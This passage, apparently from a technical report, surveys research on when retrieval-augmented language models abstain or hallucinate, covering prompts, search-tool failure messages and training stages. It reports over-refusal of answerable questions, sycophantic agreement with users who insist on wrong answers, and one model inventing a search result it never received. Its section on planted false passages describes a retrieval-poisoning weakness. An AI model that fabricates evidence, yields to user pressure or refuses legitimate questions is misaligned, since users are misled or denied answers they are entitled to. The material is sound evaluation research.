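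An older method changes the question instead of adding a rule. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) presents the context as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's opinion. In the kettle example, the prompt might read: "Bob said that customers may return unused goods within 3 days. In Bob's opinion, how long do they have?" The model may have learned the shop's refund period in training, but it can't have learned Bob's opinion, so it has to use his statement to answer. Of the methods tested, this one and worked examples with false contexts were the most effective.

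### Permitting "I don't know"

A model restricted to the documents also needs instructions for when they don't contain the answer. *PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper mainly about a training method, compared four prompts on Llama 3.3 70B. All four began with an instruction that the model could apologize "rather than fabricating facts" if the references didn't help. The prompts differed in the reasoning steps that came after the question.

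| Prompt | Correct (%) | Hallucinated (%) | No full answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three reasoning steps | 69.9 | 18.4 | 11.7 |
| B: reworded steps that stress "I don't know" | 63.2 | 15.5 | 21.4 |
| C: prompt B without that stress | 69.2 | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| D: no steps, only a request to think first | 69.3 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Repeating the permission in prompt B almost doubled the non-answers, from 11.7% to 21.4%. Hallucinations fell from 18.4% to 15.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 69.9% to 63.2%. Prompt B also reworded the other steps, so prompt C is the better comparison, and it gives nearly the same result.

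Switching from prompt C to prompt B reduced correct answers by 6.0 points and hallucinated answers by 3.2 points. About a third of the lost answers were therefore hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of all answers under C. The extra emphasis in B did better than removing answers at random, but it still removed more correct answers than hallucinated ones.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer counts as 1, a non-answer as 0 and a hallucination as −*k*, prompt B is better than C when:

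3.2 × *k* > 6.0, that is, if *k* > 1.9

A clinic would probably set *k* well above 2, while a shop might not. Kachuee and colleagues use *k* = 1 in their score, which ranks B last.

Strongly encouraging a model to decline can also hide the behavior an evaluator wants to measure. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of outdated facts in the memory of AI agents, tests whether a model picks the newer of two statements. Under an early prompt that encouraged the reply UNKNOWN, the model answered only 11 of 74 questions correctly when it had both statements. It declined so often that the score didn't show how often it would have chosen the outdated fact, so the researchers dropped the encouragement.

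### Missing evidence and false evidence

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, August 2026) tested three small models: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each question came with five passages that either contained the answer, lacked it, or included one passage in which a program had replaced the answer with a wrong one. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, the program changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer".

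The basic prompt was "Answer the question using ONLY the provided context". A second version added an abstention cue, telling the model to abstain if "the context does not contain enough information to answer the question". A third asked the model to reason about whether the context was sufficient before answering. The last two rows of the table are two-pass checks rather than prompts. They compare the model's answer from the context with its closed-book answer and abstain if the two conflict. The figures are averages over the three models and two sets of questions.

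| Method | Answered, answer present (%) | Answered, answer missing (%) | Answered, false passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 91.7 | 6 | 58.2 |
| Abstention cue | 79.3 | Under 1 | 41.6 |
| Cue plus reasoning | 78.5 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Two passes, comparing the answers | 33.4 | Under 1 | 13.3 |
| Two passes, comparing the passages with the closed-book answer | 54.7 | Under 1 | 14.0 |

When the answer was missing, the models rarely answered, even without the cue. This is probably because the output format required every reply to begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain", so the basic prompt already gave them permission to decline. Anyone who wants a baseline without that permission has to check the format as well as the instructions.

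When the retrieved documents contained the answer, the cue turned 378 of the basic prompt's answers into abstentions. By strict scoring, 54.2% of those answers had been wrong, so the cue also removed many correct ones. About 43% of all the basic prompt's answers were wrong by the same scoring, so the cue was only somewhat better than chance at finding wrong answers.

False passages misled the models much more often. Across all five methods, 59.6% of the answers they gave from them repeated the planted error, and only 4.3% were right. Setiawan concludes that an abstention prompt makes a model check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

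That conclusion follows almost directly from the prompt's wording. A passage naming Anne Archer is sufficient context by Joren and colleagues' definition, and a model told to use only the context is following instructions when it answers "Anne Archer". The 41.6% therefore measures how vulnerable such a system is to false documents, not how badly the models follow instructions.

To catch a false passage, the system has to compare it with something. It can use the models' own memory, but comparing their answers from memory with their answers from the passages made the models decline half of the questions they had answered correctly with good passages and the cue. These models are small and have limited knowledge, so larger ones might decline fewer of these questions.

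### Describing the cases for abstaining

A cue that mentions only missing information doesn't cover other problems, but a longer prompt can name them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes a sample prompt that tells the model to abstain if the question is unanswerable, contains false premises, is ambiguous, or contains contradictions. For Brindle's, a prompt might read: "If the documents give no refund period, or if two current pages give different ones, explain the problem instead of answering."

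Listing more cases in the prompt also gives a model more reasons to decline when it shouldn't. In Ming and colleagues' test, telling models to report conflicts made them less accurate on consistent passages. A list should contain only the defects that occur in the real documents, and the test needs items without defects to measure how much the list reduces accuracy on them.

Worked examples can also make a model abstain when it should answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) compared four prompts on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using questions about facts that change over time. The prompt with negative examples made the model abstain more often both when it should and when it shouldn't. The result comes from one very small model, but it is a reason to include answerable examples alongside unanswerable ones.

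### Asking for reasoning first

Asking the models Setiawan tested to reason before deciding seems to have helped a little, lowering the answer rate on false passages from 41.6% to 37.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from Phi, whose rate on single-fact questions fell from 43.1% to 25.7%. Llama's stayed at 74.3% and Qwen's fell by one point. Phi also declined to answer 16.2% of the single-fact questions that it had answered correctly with good passages and the cue alone.

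A more basic problem is that the test's output format required the models to write "answer" or "abstain" before their reasoning. The test therefore doesn't show how reasoning first would have affected their decisions. A prompt that requires reasoning first needs an output format that puts the reasoning before the decision.

In Kachuee and colleagues' test, prompt D, which simply asked the model to think, did about as well as prompt A, which scripted three steps. Stressing "I don't know" within the scripted steps, however, made a large difference. All four prompts asked for some thinking, so the test can't show whether thinking itself helps.

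An instruction to verify a proposed answer can have opposite effects on two models. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) added "Treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis" to a prompt, with instructions to check the answer against the evidence and abstain if the evidence was too weak. Half of the 72 replies per prompt were based on passages that didn't contain the answer. With the addition, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano's abstentions rose from 2 to 13, and its wrong answers fell from 39 to 25. Qwen3 4B's abstentions fell from 21 to 13, and its wrong answers rose from 12 to 27. The test used only nine different questions, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that the two models changed in opposite directions.

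### Where to put the instruction

Developers can put an instruction in the system prompt or in the user's message. The system prompt comes before the conversation and usually stays the same for every user. The user's message also contains the question and the documents, and the instruction can come before or after the question.

*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) found almost no difference in accuracy between putting the instruction in the system prompt (60.4%), before the question (59.6%) and after it (60.6%). One copy produced most of the improvement in how well replies followed the instruction, and further copies added little. Repeating the permission mattered far more in Kachuee and colleagues' prompt B, probably because the repetition was worded more strongly and came at the step where the model wrote its answer.

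Averages can hide opposite effects in different models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models the same 160 rules for writing an essay. When the rules moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. The rules covered essay writing rather than abstention, but the result is a reason to test more than one model before choosing where to put instructions.

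Moving an instruction from the system prompt to the end of the user's message changes both the type of message it appears in and its position in the text. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a study of attempts to talk models out of correct answers, separates these effects by putting the same paragraph at the end of the system prompt, at the start of the user's message, or after the question and its answer options. The first two places are next to each other in the text, so a difference in results between them comes from the type of message. The last two are both in the user's message, so a difference between them comes from the position. The same three placements would work for a grounding instruction.

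### When the search tool reports that it found nothing

The system can also tell the model that evidence is missing when a search fails. Most search tools never do this, because they return the closest passages even if none is relevant. *Search Engines Never Say No* tested the effect of having the tool report a failure instead. The models worked as agents and could run up to eight searches per question, so they didn't all read the same passages.

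The researchers ran each of 557 questions once with a full collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once with the answer deleted from it. The normal tool returned five passages either way. When the answer had been deleted, the changed tool returned the message "No reliable results were found for this query", with a note that the collection might not contain the information. The researchers did not tell the models in the prompt to expect this message.

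The researchers also tested the normal tool with a sentence added to the system prompt instructing the model that, without supporting evidence, "you must answer unknown rather than guess". The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, averaged over both question sets.

| Model | Normal tool (%) | Sentence in system prompt (%) | Message from tool (%) | Message plus advice to answer "unknown" (%) |
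|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | Not tested | 1 | 5 |

For the two Qwen3 models and Haiku 4.5 together, the message raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and reduced wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The sentence in the system prompt raised abstention only to 32.3%. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the system-prompt sentence had the larger effect, raising average abstention from 1.4% to 17.3%, compared with 3.2% for the message.

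After the message, the two newer Claude models answered from memory and were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions. The message reported a failed search, but nothing told the models not to use what they knew, so this wasn't really disobedience.

The system-prompt sentence made Opus 5.5 withhold many correct answers. On one set of questions, its abstentions rose by 21 points. Its correct answers from memory fell by 19.4 points, from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell by only 2.3 points. This change is good for a system in which every answer must come from a document, but very bad for a user who just wants the right answer.

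Search-R1, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to search, ignored the message and sometimes made up a result. After four failed searches, it wrote that it had "found out" that Laertes's father is Polonius. This is true, but no search had returned it.

The wording of the message also mattered. For the two Qwen3 models and Haiku 4.5, average abstention was:

- 79.5% with only the code NULL_RESULT, and 79.4% with an empty list
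- 83.7% with the explanation
- 92.5% with the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown"
- 29.2% with a warning of low confidence above the usual passages

The warning did little because the models still had passages to answer from. A developer who knows a search has failed should therefore leave the passages out.

In practice, the tool has to estimate whether a search has failed. The researchers knew which searches had failed because they had deleted the answers, and they never sent the failure message on answerable questions. A simple detector based on search scores sent the message on only 16% and 37% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, and Qwen3 8B then abstained on about 26% of the unanswerable questions in each set. A language model that judged the passages detected 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, but it also reported a failure on about 30%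 of the answerable ones.

### What came earlier in the conversation

An earlier message can change how often a model abstains, even when the instructions and documents stay the same. In November 2026, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models on-topic passages that didn't contain the answer. In one version, the conversation included the model's own earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence. In another, the user insisted on that wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the change in abstention compared with a conversation that included neither.

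| Model | Confident earlier answer (points) | Insistent user (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |

Gemma abstained much less often after a confident answer, and gpt-oss abstained much more often when the user pressed it. Nemotron hardly changed because it almost never abstained in the first place. The insistent prompt changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once, and a refusal to confirm the claim may have counted as abstention. The test can't show which of these caused gpt-oss's increase.

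When the passages contained the answer, a user who insisted on a wrong one lowered Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2% to 40.3%, mostly because the model agreed with the user. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, and it abstained more often than it agreed. A test with only single questions would miss both effects, so an evaluation of a chat assistant should include some questions that follow earlier turns of conversation.

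### Whether one prompt gives a fair comparison

Giving every model the same prompt is a fair test only of which model does best with that prompt. That is the right test for a firm that has a fixed prompt and wants to choose a model for it. Tripathi and colleagues used the same prompt for all 13 models partly because businesses often do so, and they acknowledge that prompts tailored to each model might have given different results.

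A single prompt can't support a general claim that one model is more cautious than another. With Setiawan's basic prompt, Phi and Llama looked the same, answering 81.7% and 82.7% of the single-fact questions with a false passage. With the abstention cue, they answered 43.1% and 74.3%. The difference between the two changes measures how much the comparison depends on the prompt:

(81.7 − 43.1) − (82.7 − 74.3) = 38.6 − 8.4 = 30.2 points

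Phi's better figure also came with a drawback, because with the cue it answered only 56.2% of the single-fact questions whose passages did contain the answer, compared with 89.4% for Llama. An evaluator who used only one of these prompts, or only the false passages, would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Tailoring the prompt to each model is also fair if every model gets the same effort, and it suits a firm that would adjust its prompt anyway. But the best of several prompts will look better than it really is if the same questions are used to choose it and to score it. For most comparisons, a small set of prompts given to every model is enough:

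1. Decide whether the model may use outside knowledge, and write down the right response to each item. This has to stay the same for all the prompts, because it determines which replies count as errors.
2. Write a base prompt, such as "Answer only from the documents below. If they do not contain the answer, say so."
3. Write three or four variants with one change each. One might add "Also say so if two current documents disagree." Another might ask the model to quote the relevant passage before answering, and a third might move the instruction after the question.
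4. Keep the passages, the output format and any earlier turns the same. If a variant needs a different format, test the base prompt in that format too.
5. Run every model with every prompt on answerable items, items with missing evidence, and items with false or conflicting passages. Three models, five prompts and 300 items make 4,500 replies.
6. Publish the over-refusal rate, the missed-refusal rate and the share of correct answers for each combination of model and prompt. If one model is more cautious with every prompt, the claim is fairly safe. If the order changes, report which prompt favors which model.
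7. To choose a prompt for each model, use half of the items, then report the scores on the other half.

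## How training makes models differ

Two models can respond differently to the same prompt because training has shaped what information each one retains and how readily it declines to answer. Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In reinforcement learning, it generates replies and a program rewards the good ones.

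### What pretraining leaves in memory

Pretraining supplies most of a model's parametric knowledge, which is all it can fall back on when the passages lack an answer. It also leaves gaps that the model tends to fill with plausible errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model that fits its training text well will state some falsehoods even if the text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the result is roughly:

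error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − calibration error − small corrections

Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A shop's refund period, like a birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. A famous chain's refund period appears on many pages, but a small shop's may appear on only one. A model asked about the small shop without its returns page will probably produce a believable number of days. Retrieval solves this when it finds the page. When it doesn't, the model has to decline to answer, which it learns to do mainly in the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues don't think fabrication is inevitable, because a system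 that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never fabricate.

### Learning from example answers

If nearly every training example answers its question, a model has little chance to learn when not to answer. *AbstentionBench* tested this on Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. SFT made the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B better at abstaining on most kinds of unanswerable question, but correct abstention fell sharply on questions about a context that lacks a necessary detail. These questions are the most like RAG with a failed search, and abstention on them probably fell because the training examples included few of them.

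Zhou and colleagues found that adding refusals to the training examples can make a model decline more questions it knows the answer to, especially when the prompt contains documents. They used R-tuning, which finds the questions a model can't answer from memory and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. The training examples contain no documents. When tested without documents, the trained Qwen2.5 7B declined 10.5% of the questions it had known before the training, up from zero. With ten irrelevant passages in the prompt, it declined 67.8% of those questions, up from 35.5% before the training.

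Zhou and colleagues also tried adding passages to the training examples. The table compares the results on 300 questions, about half of which the model could answer from memory. The percentages are calculated from the published rates.

| Extra training | Ten irrelevant passages: declined, answer unknown / known (%) | One good passage among ten: correct / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 / 36 | 86 / 0 |
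| R-tuning | 76 / 68 | 79 / 7 |
| Examples with irrelevant passages only | 58 / 27 | 64 / 23 |
| The same, plus examples that include a good passage | 10 / 2 | 83 / 0 |

R-tuning made the model decline far more often but hardly improved its ability to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Training on examples with irrelevant passages improved that ability more. However, it also made the model decline when the prompt contained a good passage, and its correct answers fell from 86% to 64%. Adding examples with good passages removed those refusals, but the model then almost never declined.

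A strict grounding instruction would justify declining to answer when every passage is irrelevant, but not when one of them has the answer. The test covers only one small model, so others may balance answering and refusing better. Still, anyone who trains a model to refuse should train and test it on both kinds of context.

*PRISMRAG*, whose prompts came up earlier, is mainly a way of using examples to make a model read better. Kachuee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 10,342 examples of two kinds:

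- **Distractors.** A language model copies the passage with the answer and changes the names, places or dates, so that the copy looks relevant but isn't. The example contains both passages and the right answer. There are 2,589 of these.
- **Planning.** The model writes a plan for the question, follows it step by step, and then answers. Kachuee and colleagues kept only examples whose reasoning another prompt rated highly and whose answer was right.

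Across 12 test sets, the average factuality score (the share of correct answers minus the share of hallucinated ones) rose from 78.4% to 83.8%. It rose from 58% to 82% on TechQA, a set of technical support questions, largely because the model left fewer questions unanswered. But it fell from 83% to 71% on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, and from 93% to 89% on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several passages. Each of these sets had only 100 questions, so the HotpotQA drop could easily be chance. The FinQA drop is less likely to be chance, and a bank should test for it before using such a model.

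Kachuee and colleagues also trained the same model on final answers alone, using the same source material and number of examples. Its average score fell below the original model's, to 73.1%, and its HotpotQA score fell to 63%. A correct final answer is therefore not enough to make a good training example.

### Learning from pairs of replies

SFT gives a model examples of what to write, and preference training also gives it examples of what to avoid. In the kettle example, when the retrieved page doesn't mention refunds, the preferred reply might be "The documents do not give a refund period" and the rejected one "60 days".

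The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss:

loss = −log *σ*(*τ* × [log(*π*(*y*₁)/*π*₀(*y*₁)) − log(*π*(*y*₂)/*π*₀(*y*₂))])

Here *y*₁ is the preferred reply and *y*₂ the rejected one. *π* is the probability the model being trained gives a reply, and *π*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *τ* sets how strongly the pair counts. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

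OLMo-2's developers release its training data and intermediate versions, which let Muhamed and colleagues compare the models after SFT and again after DPO. Refusal accuracy improved at every model size and rose 3.4-fold at 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that preference training can change how a model refuses, because each pair of models has the same pretraining and SFT.

Refusal accuracy was still low after DPO, ranging from 5.1% for the smallest model to 19.3% for the largest, compared with 73.0% for the best commercial model in the same test. The 7-billion-parameter model was the only one whose answer accuracy did not improve, so part of its large gain may be extra caution. Refusal accuracy also requires the right code, so some of the gain may come from following the format better.

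#### Trust-Align

In Trust-Align, Song and colleagues used DPO to train models to answer with citations. The preferred reply contains only claims that the documents support, with citations, or is a refusal if the documents support none. The rejected reply has a fault such as an unsupported claim or a needless refusal. The error rates below, calculated from the published recall figures, are for QAMPARI, where most questions are unanswerable.

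| Model | Missed refusal (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Citation score | TRUST-SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model after SFT | 12.3 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| Open model after Trust-Align | 10.9 | 50.2 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | 62.7 | 1.0 | 35.5 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 58.3 | 2.7 | 32.8 | 39.8 |

The open model trained with Trust-Align scores well above the commercial models on TRUST-SCORE, but it declined half of the questions it should have answered. The share of questions it declined was 39 percentage points higher for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, compared with 40 points for SFT alone, 36 for GPT-4 and 39 for Claude 3.5. On this test set, the trained model was much more cautious than GPT-4 but only slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Compared with SFT alone, preference training mostly improved the citations.

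#### Context-DPO

Context-DPO trains a model on pairs of replies for cases where a document contradicts what the model learned earlier. The preferred reply follows the document, and the rejected reply repeats what the model learned. For the returns page that says "3 days" because a zero was dropped from "30 days", the preferred reply would be "3 days" and the rejected reply would be "30 days".

Training on pairs of documents and answers also rewards the model for repeating a document's mistakes. It doesn't teach the model to decline to answer unless the training data includes documents that don't contain the answer.

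#### Divide-Then-Align and ERA

Divide-Then-Align (DTA) instead makes the preferred reply depend on what the model knows and what the passages contain. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, build on the same four-way division. To find out what a model knows, they ask each question several times without passages and check whether enough of the answers are right. GPT-4o then judges whether the passages contain the answer. The pairs in ERA are:

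| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The right answer | Wrong answers from the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The right answer | Wrong answers; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any answer, even the right one |

The last row is a sensible precaution, because a right answer in that case can only be a lucky guess. The second row is more debatable because it trains the model to answer from memory when the passages fail, which breaks a grounding instruction. A firm that needs every answer to come from its documents would have to make "I don't know" the preferred reply in that case. ERA would also train the model to prefer "30 days" for the page with the dropped zero if the model knew the true period, while Context-DPO would train it to do the opposite.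 Two developers who both want reliability could therefore train the same model on the same question and passages and get opposite answers.

ERA also estimates how certain the model is and gives some pairs more weight. It adds two small classifiers to the model, one that reads its internal state when the prompt contains the passages and one that reads it when the prompt contains only the question. Each classifier divides a total of 1 among "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict between them is:

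*κ* = *S*₁ × *U*₂ + *U*₁ × *S*₂

*S* and *U* are the shares for "supported" and "unsupported". The subscript 1 marks the classifier that sees only the question, and 2 marks the one that also sees the passages. If the first classifier gives 0.7 for "supported" and 0.1 for "unsupported", and the second gives 0.1 and 0.8, the conflict *κ* is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. The pair's training weight is then 1 + *γ* × *κ* × (1 − uncertainty with passages). With *γ* set to 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the weight is about 1.5, so the pair counts about 50% more than usual.

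Shin and colleagues define "supported" to mean that the passages contain the right answer. A classifier that hasn't seen the passages can only guess from the question whether they do, and *κ* measures how much the passages change that guess. They describe *κ* as the conflict between memory and the documents, but it doesn't measure whether the two give different answers.

The results below are for three sets of questions with three retrieved passages each. "Unanswerable" means that neither the model's memory nor the passages had the answer.

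| Model and method | Answerable: answered correctly (%) | Unanswerable: declined (%) | Refusals that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, DTA | 43.6 | 47.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 62.2 | 40.8 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | 49.0 | 59.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 53.7 | 75.9 | 50.6 |

ERA answered more questions correctly than DTA with both models. With Qwen, it also failed more often to decline unanswerable questions, answering 59% of them. With Llama, it declined more of them, but half of its refusals were still mistakes.

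Shin and colleagues also tested both methods with Qwen on questions about news events, which were unlike the training questions. DTA declined most of the unanswerable questions but also a great many answerable ones, much as the R-tuned model did when given irrelevant passages. ERA's score for answering was about twice DTA's. The DTA figures come from a run by its competitors, so they may understate its performance.

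### Rewards that favor guessing

In reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether a model scores higher by guessing or by declining to answer. Suppose the page doesn't give the period, the model assigns a 40% probability to 30 days, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Answering "30 days" scores 0.4 on average and declining scores 0, so the model should guess, even at a probability of 1%.

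Now suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points. At confidence *p*, answering beats declining if:

*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*) > 0, that is, if *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward for the 40% guess | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Any above 0% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 75% |
| 9 | −5.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*) so that a model answers only when its confidence is above *t*. They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.

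A common training method has the model write a group of replies to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For example, a group of ten replies might contain two correct guesses, six wrong guesses and two refusals. If correct guesses earn 1 and all other replies earn 0, the average reward is 0.2. The refusals are below average, so training makes them less likely. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess, the average is (2 − 6)/10 = −0.4. The refusals, still at 0, are now above average, so training makes them more likely.

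In a RAG system, even penalizing wrong answers doesn't quite produce the right behavior. A model that is 95% sure of a refund period from memory would still answer when the retrieved page doesn't state it, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Teaching a model to stay within the documents requires a reward that depends on whether they support the answer.

Kalai and colleagues blame evaluation as much as training, since developers want high scores on well-known tests. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before it answers, so that it can adjust its caution instead of guessing what the evaluator wants. The calculation proves that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing, but it doesn't measure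 how much those tests have changed any real model.

*AbstentionBench* measured how often Tülu 3 correctly abstained from answering after each stage of its training. Correct abstention mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, then fell during the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions whose fulfillment a program can check. The pattern was similar in the 70-billion-parameter version.

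*AbstentionBench* also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. One was a Llama 3.3 70B retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models correctly abstained 24% less often on average. Correct abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the models sometimes made up the missing information. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

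Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked examples and weren't trained with rewards themselves, so the 24% drop isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Most of the 20 question sets also involve no retrieval. The drop doesn't contradict the mixed results for "thinking" modes on retrieved documents, because those results compare two settings of one trained model. Still, a reward for correct final answers is a plausible reason why Search-R1 almost never abstained after a failed search.

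### Training a small part of the model

Reinforcement learning can also adjust how strongly a model draws on its memory. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, leave the model itself unchanged and train only small gates inside it. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, and which adds its output to the model's running state. SPARK multiplies that output by a number *α*:

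new state = old state + *α* × output of the feed-forward network

The gate computes a value of *α* between 0 and 2 for every word. At the start of training, *α* is always 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Values below 1 weaken the contribution of memory, and values above 1 strengthen it. Nobody knows the best value for each layer and word, so there are no examples of correct values to train on. Instead, the model writes a group of answers when given a question and its passages, and a program rewards answers that match the reference answer and have the right format.

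A training method from Li and colleagues raised Qwen3 1.7B's average score for word overlap with the right answer from 56.0 to 67.0 on six sets of questions with passages. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it to 65.5. With Li and colleagues' method, Qwen3 8B improved only from 75.1 to 75.9. On the three sets where they tested parts of the method separately, rewarding only the format produced more than half of the smaller model's total gain.

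SPARK's clearest advantage is that it damages the model less than ordinary SFT does. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 1.7B model lost 1.2 points with SPARK and 5.1 with ordinary SFT of the whole model. On ConfiQA, a set of questions whose contexts contradict common knowledge, SFT roughly halved the 8B model's scores, while SPARK raised them slightly on two of the three parts and from 21% to 30% on the third. Even so, the model trained with SPARK answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues call their reward a faithfulness reward, but it compares the answer with a reference answer, not with the passages, and they describe no reward for abstaining. SPARK is therefore a way to improve how models use passages that contain the answer, but it is not a remedy for missed refusals.

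### Reading answerability from the model's internal states

A model may already contain some of the information it needs for a good refusal. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) took 2,391 questions, replaced the real names in the documents with invented ones, and made three versions of each item, each with five documents. One version contained the answer, one lacked it, and one had two documents that gave different answers. They recorded the model's activations at the last word of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a simple classifier to identify the version from a single layer.

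The table compares the classifier with the best of four prompts that asked the model to answer, refuse or report a conflict. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Best prompt (%) | Classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B, pretrained only | 36 | 75 |
| OLMo-2 1B, after SFT | 35 | 77 |
| OLMo-2 1B, after DPO | 35 | 77 |
| OLMo-2 1B, final version | 36 | 78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 67 | 90 |
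| Qwen3.5 9B | 34 | 91 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | 82 |

The OLMo-2 rows follow one model through its training. After pretraining alone, its activations already distinguished the three cases fairly well, and the later stages added only three points. Yet none of the versions used the distinction in its replies. At least in this small model, the problem was more in using the information that evidence was missing than in detecting it.

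The prompts may work better than they appear to, because Huq and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal or a conflict only if it contained a particular phrase. A small model that declined in its own words would have received no credit. The conflicting items also contain two almost identical documents, so the classifier may partly be detecting that similarity rather than the contradiction.

A classifier of this kind could stop a system before it fabricates an answer, while adding almost no computation. But for gpt-oss-20b, it correctly identified only 69% of the answerable items, and the rest would have gone unanswered or received a false warning of a conflict. It also did worse when the prompt put the question before the documents, and worse still when it was trained on five documents and tested on more. On *RAGTruth*, whose texts are more natural, it reached 84% to 92% with four model families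 without further training. A team using one would need to train it for its own model, prompt and number of documents.

It would also need access to the activations, which providers of commercial models don't normally give. Zhou and colleagues tried an alternative that needs only the replies. They asked each question 16 times, with and without the passages, and used the agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. If the answers given without the passages were consistent enough, the system used the answer they agreed on. If neither set was consistent enough, it declined. For the model trained on examples with irrelevant passages, this raised the share of right outcomes from 67.3% with a single confidence cut-off to 72.9%, and reduced over-refusal from 46.2% to 17.6%. The test used only irrelevant passages, and asking each question dozens of times takes a lot of computation.

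### What can be inferred about commercial models

The strongest evidence about training comes from open models, because researchers can keep the starting model the same and change one training stage. These comparisons only cover models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which are older and weaker than the leading commercial ones. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini publish some information about their methods, but rarely the training examples, preference pairs and rewards that would explain why one of their models declines to answer more often than another.

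Muhamed and colleagues attribute Claude's good results partly to its "extensive refusal-oriented post-training". This is plausible, since preference training moved OLMo-2 in the same direction. But Claude also differs from the other models in size, pretraining text and many other respects, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of these differences. Changes between versions are hard to explain for the same reason. GPT-5.1's drop of almost 20 points on FACTS Grounding could come from a different reward, different training examples, or a default setting unrelated to training.

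OpenAI compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts. The two matched closely after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that later training can make a model's confidence less reliable, but the questions came with no documents and gave the model no chance to decline. Developers could measure how each training stage affects refusals by running the same answerable and unanswerable questions on the copies they save after each stage and publishing the refusal rates for both types of question.

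## Choosing a model and deciding how far to rely on it

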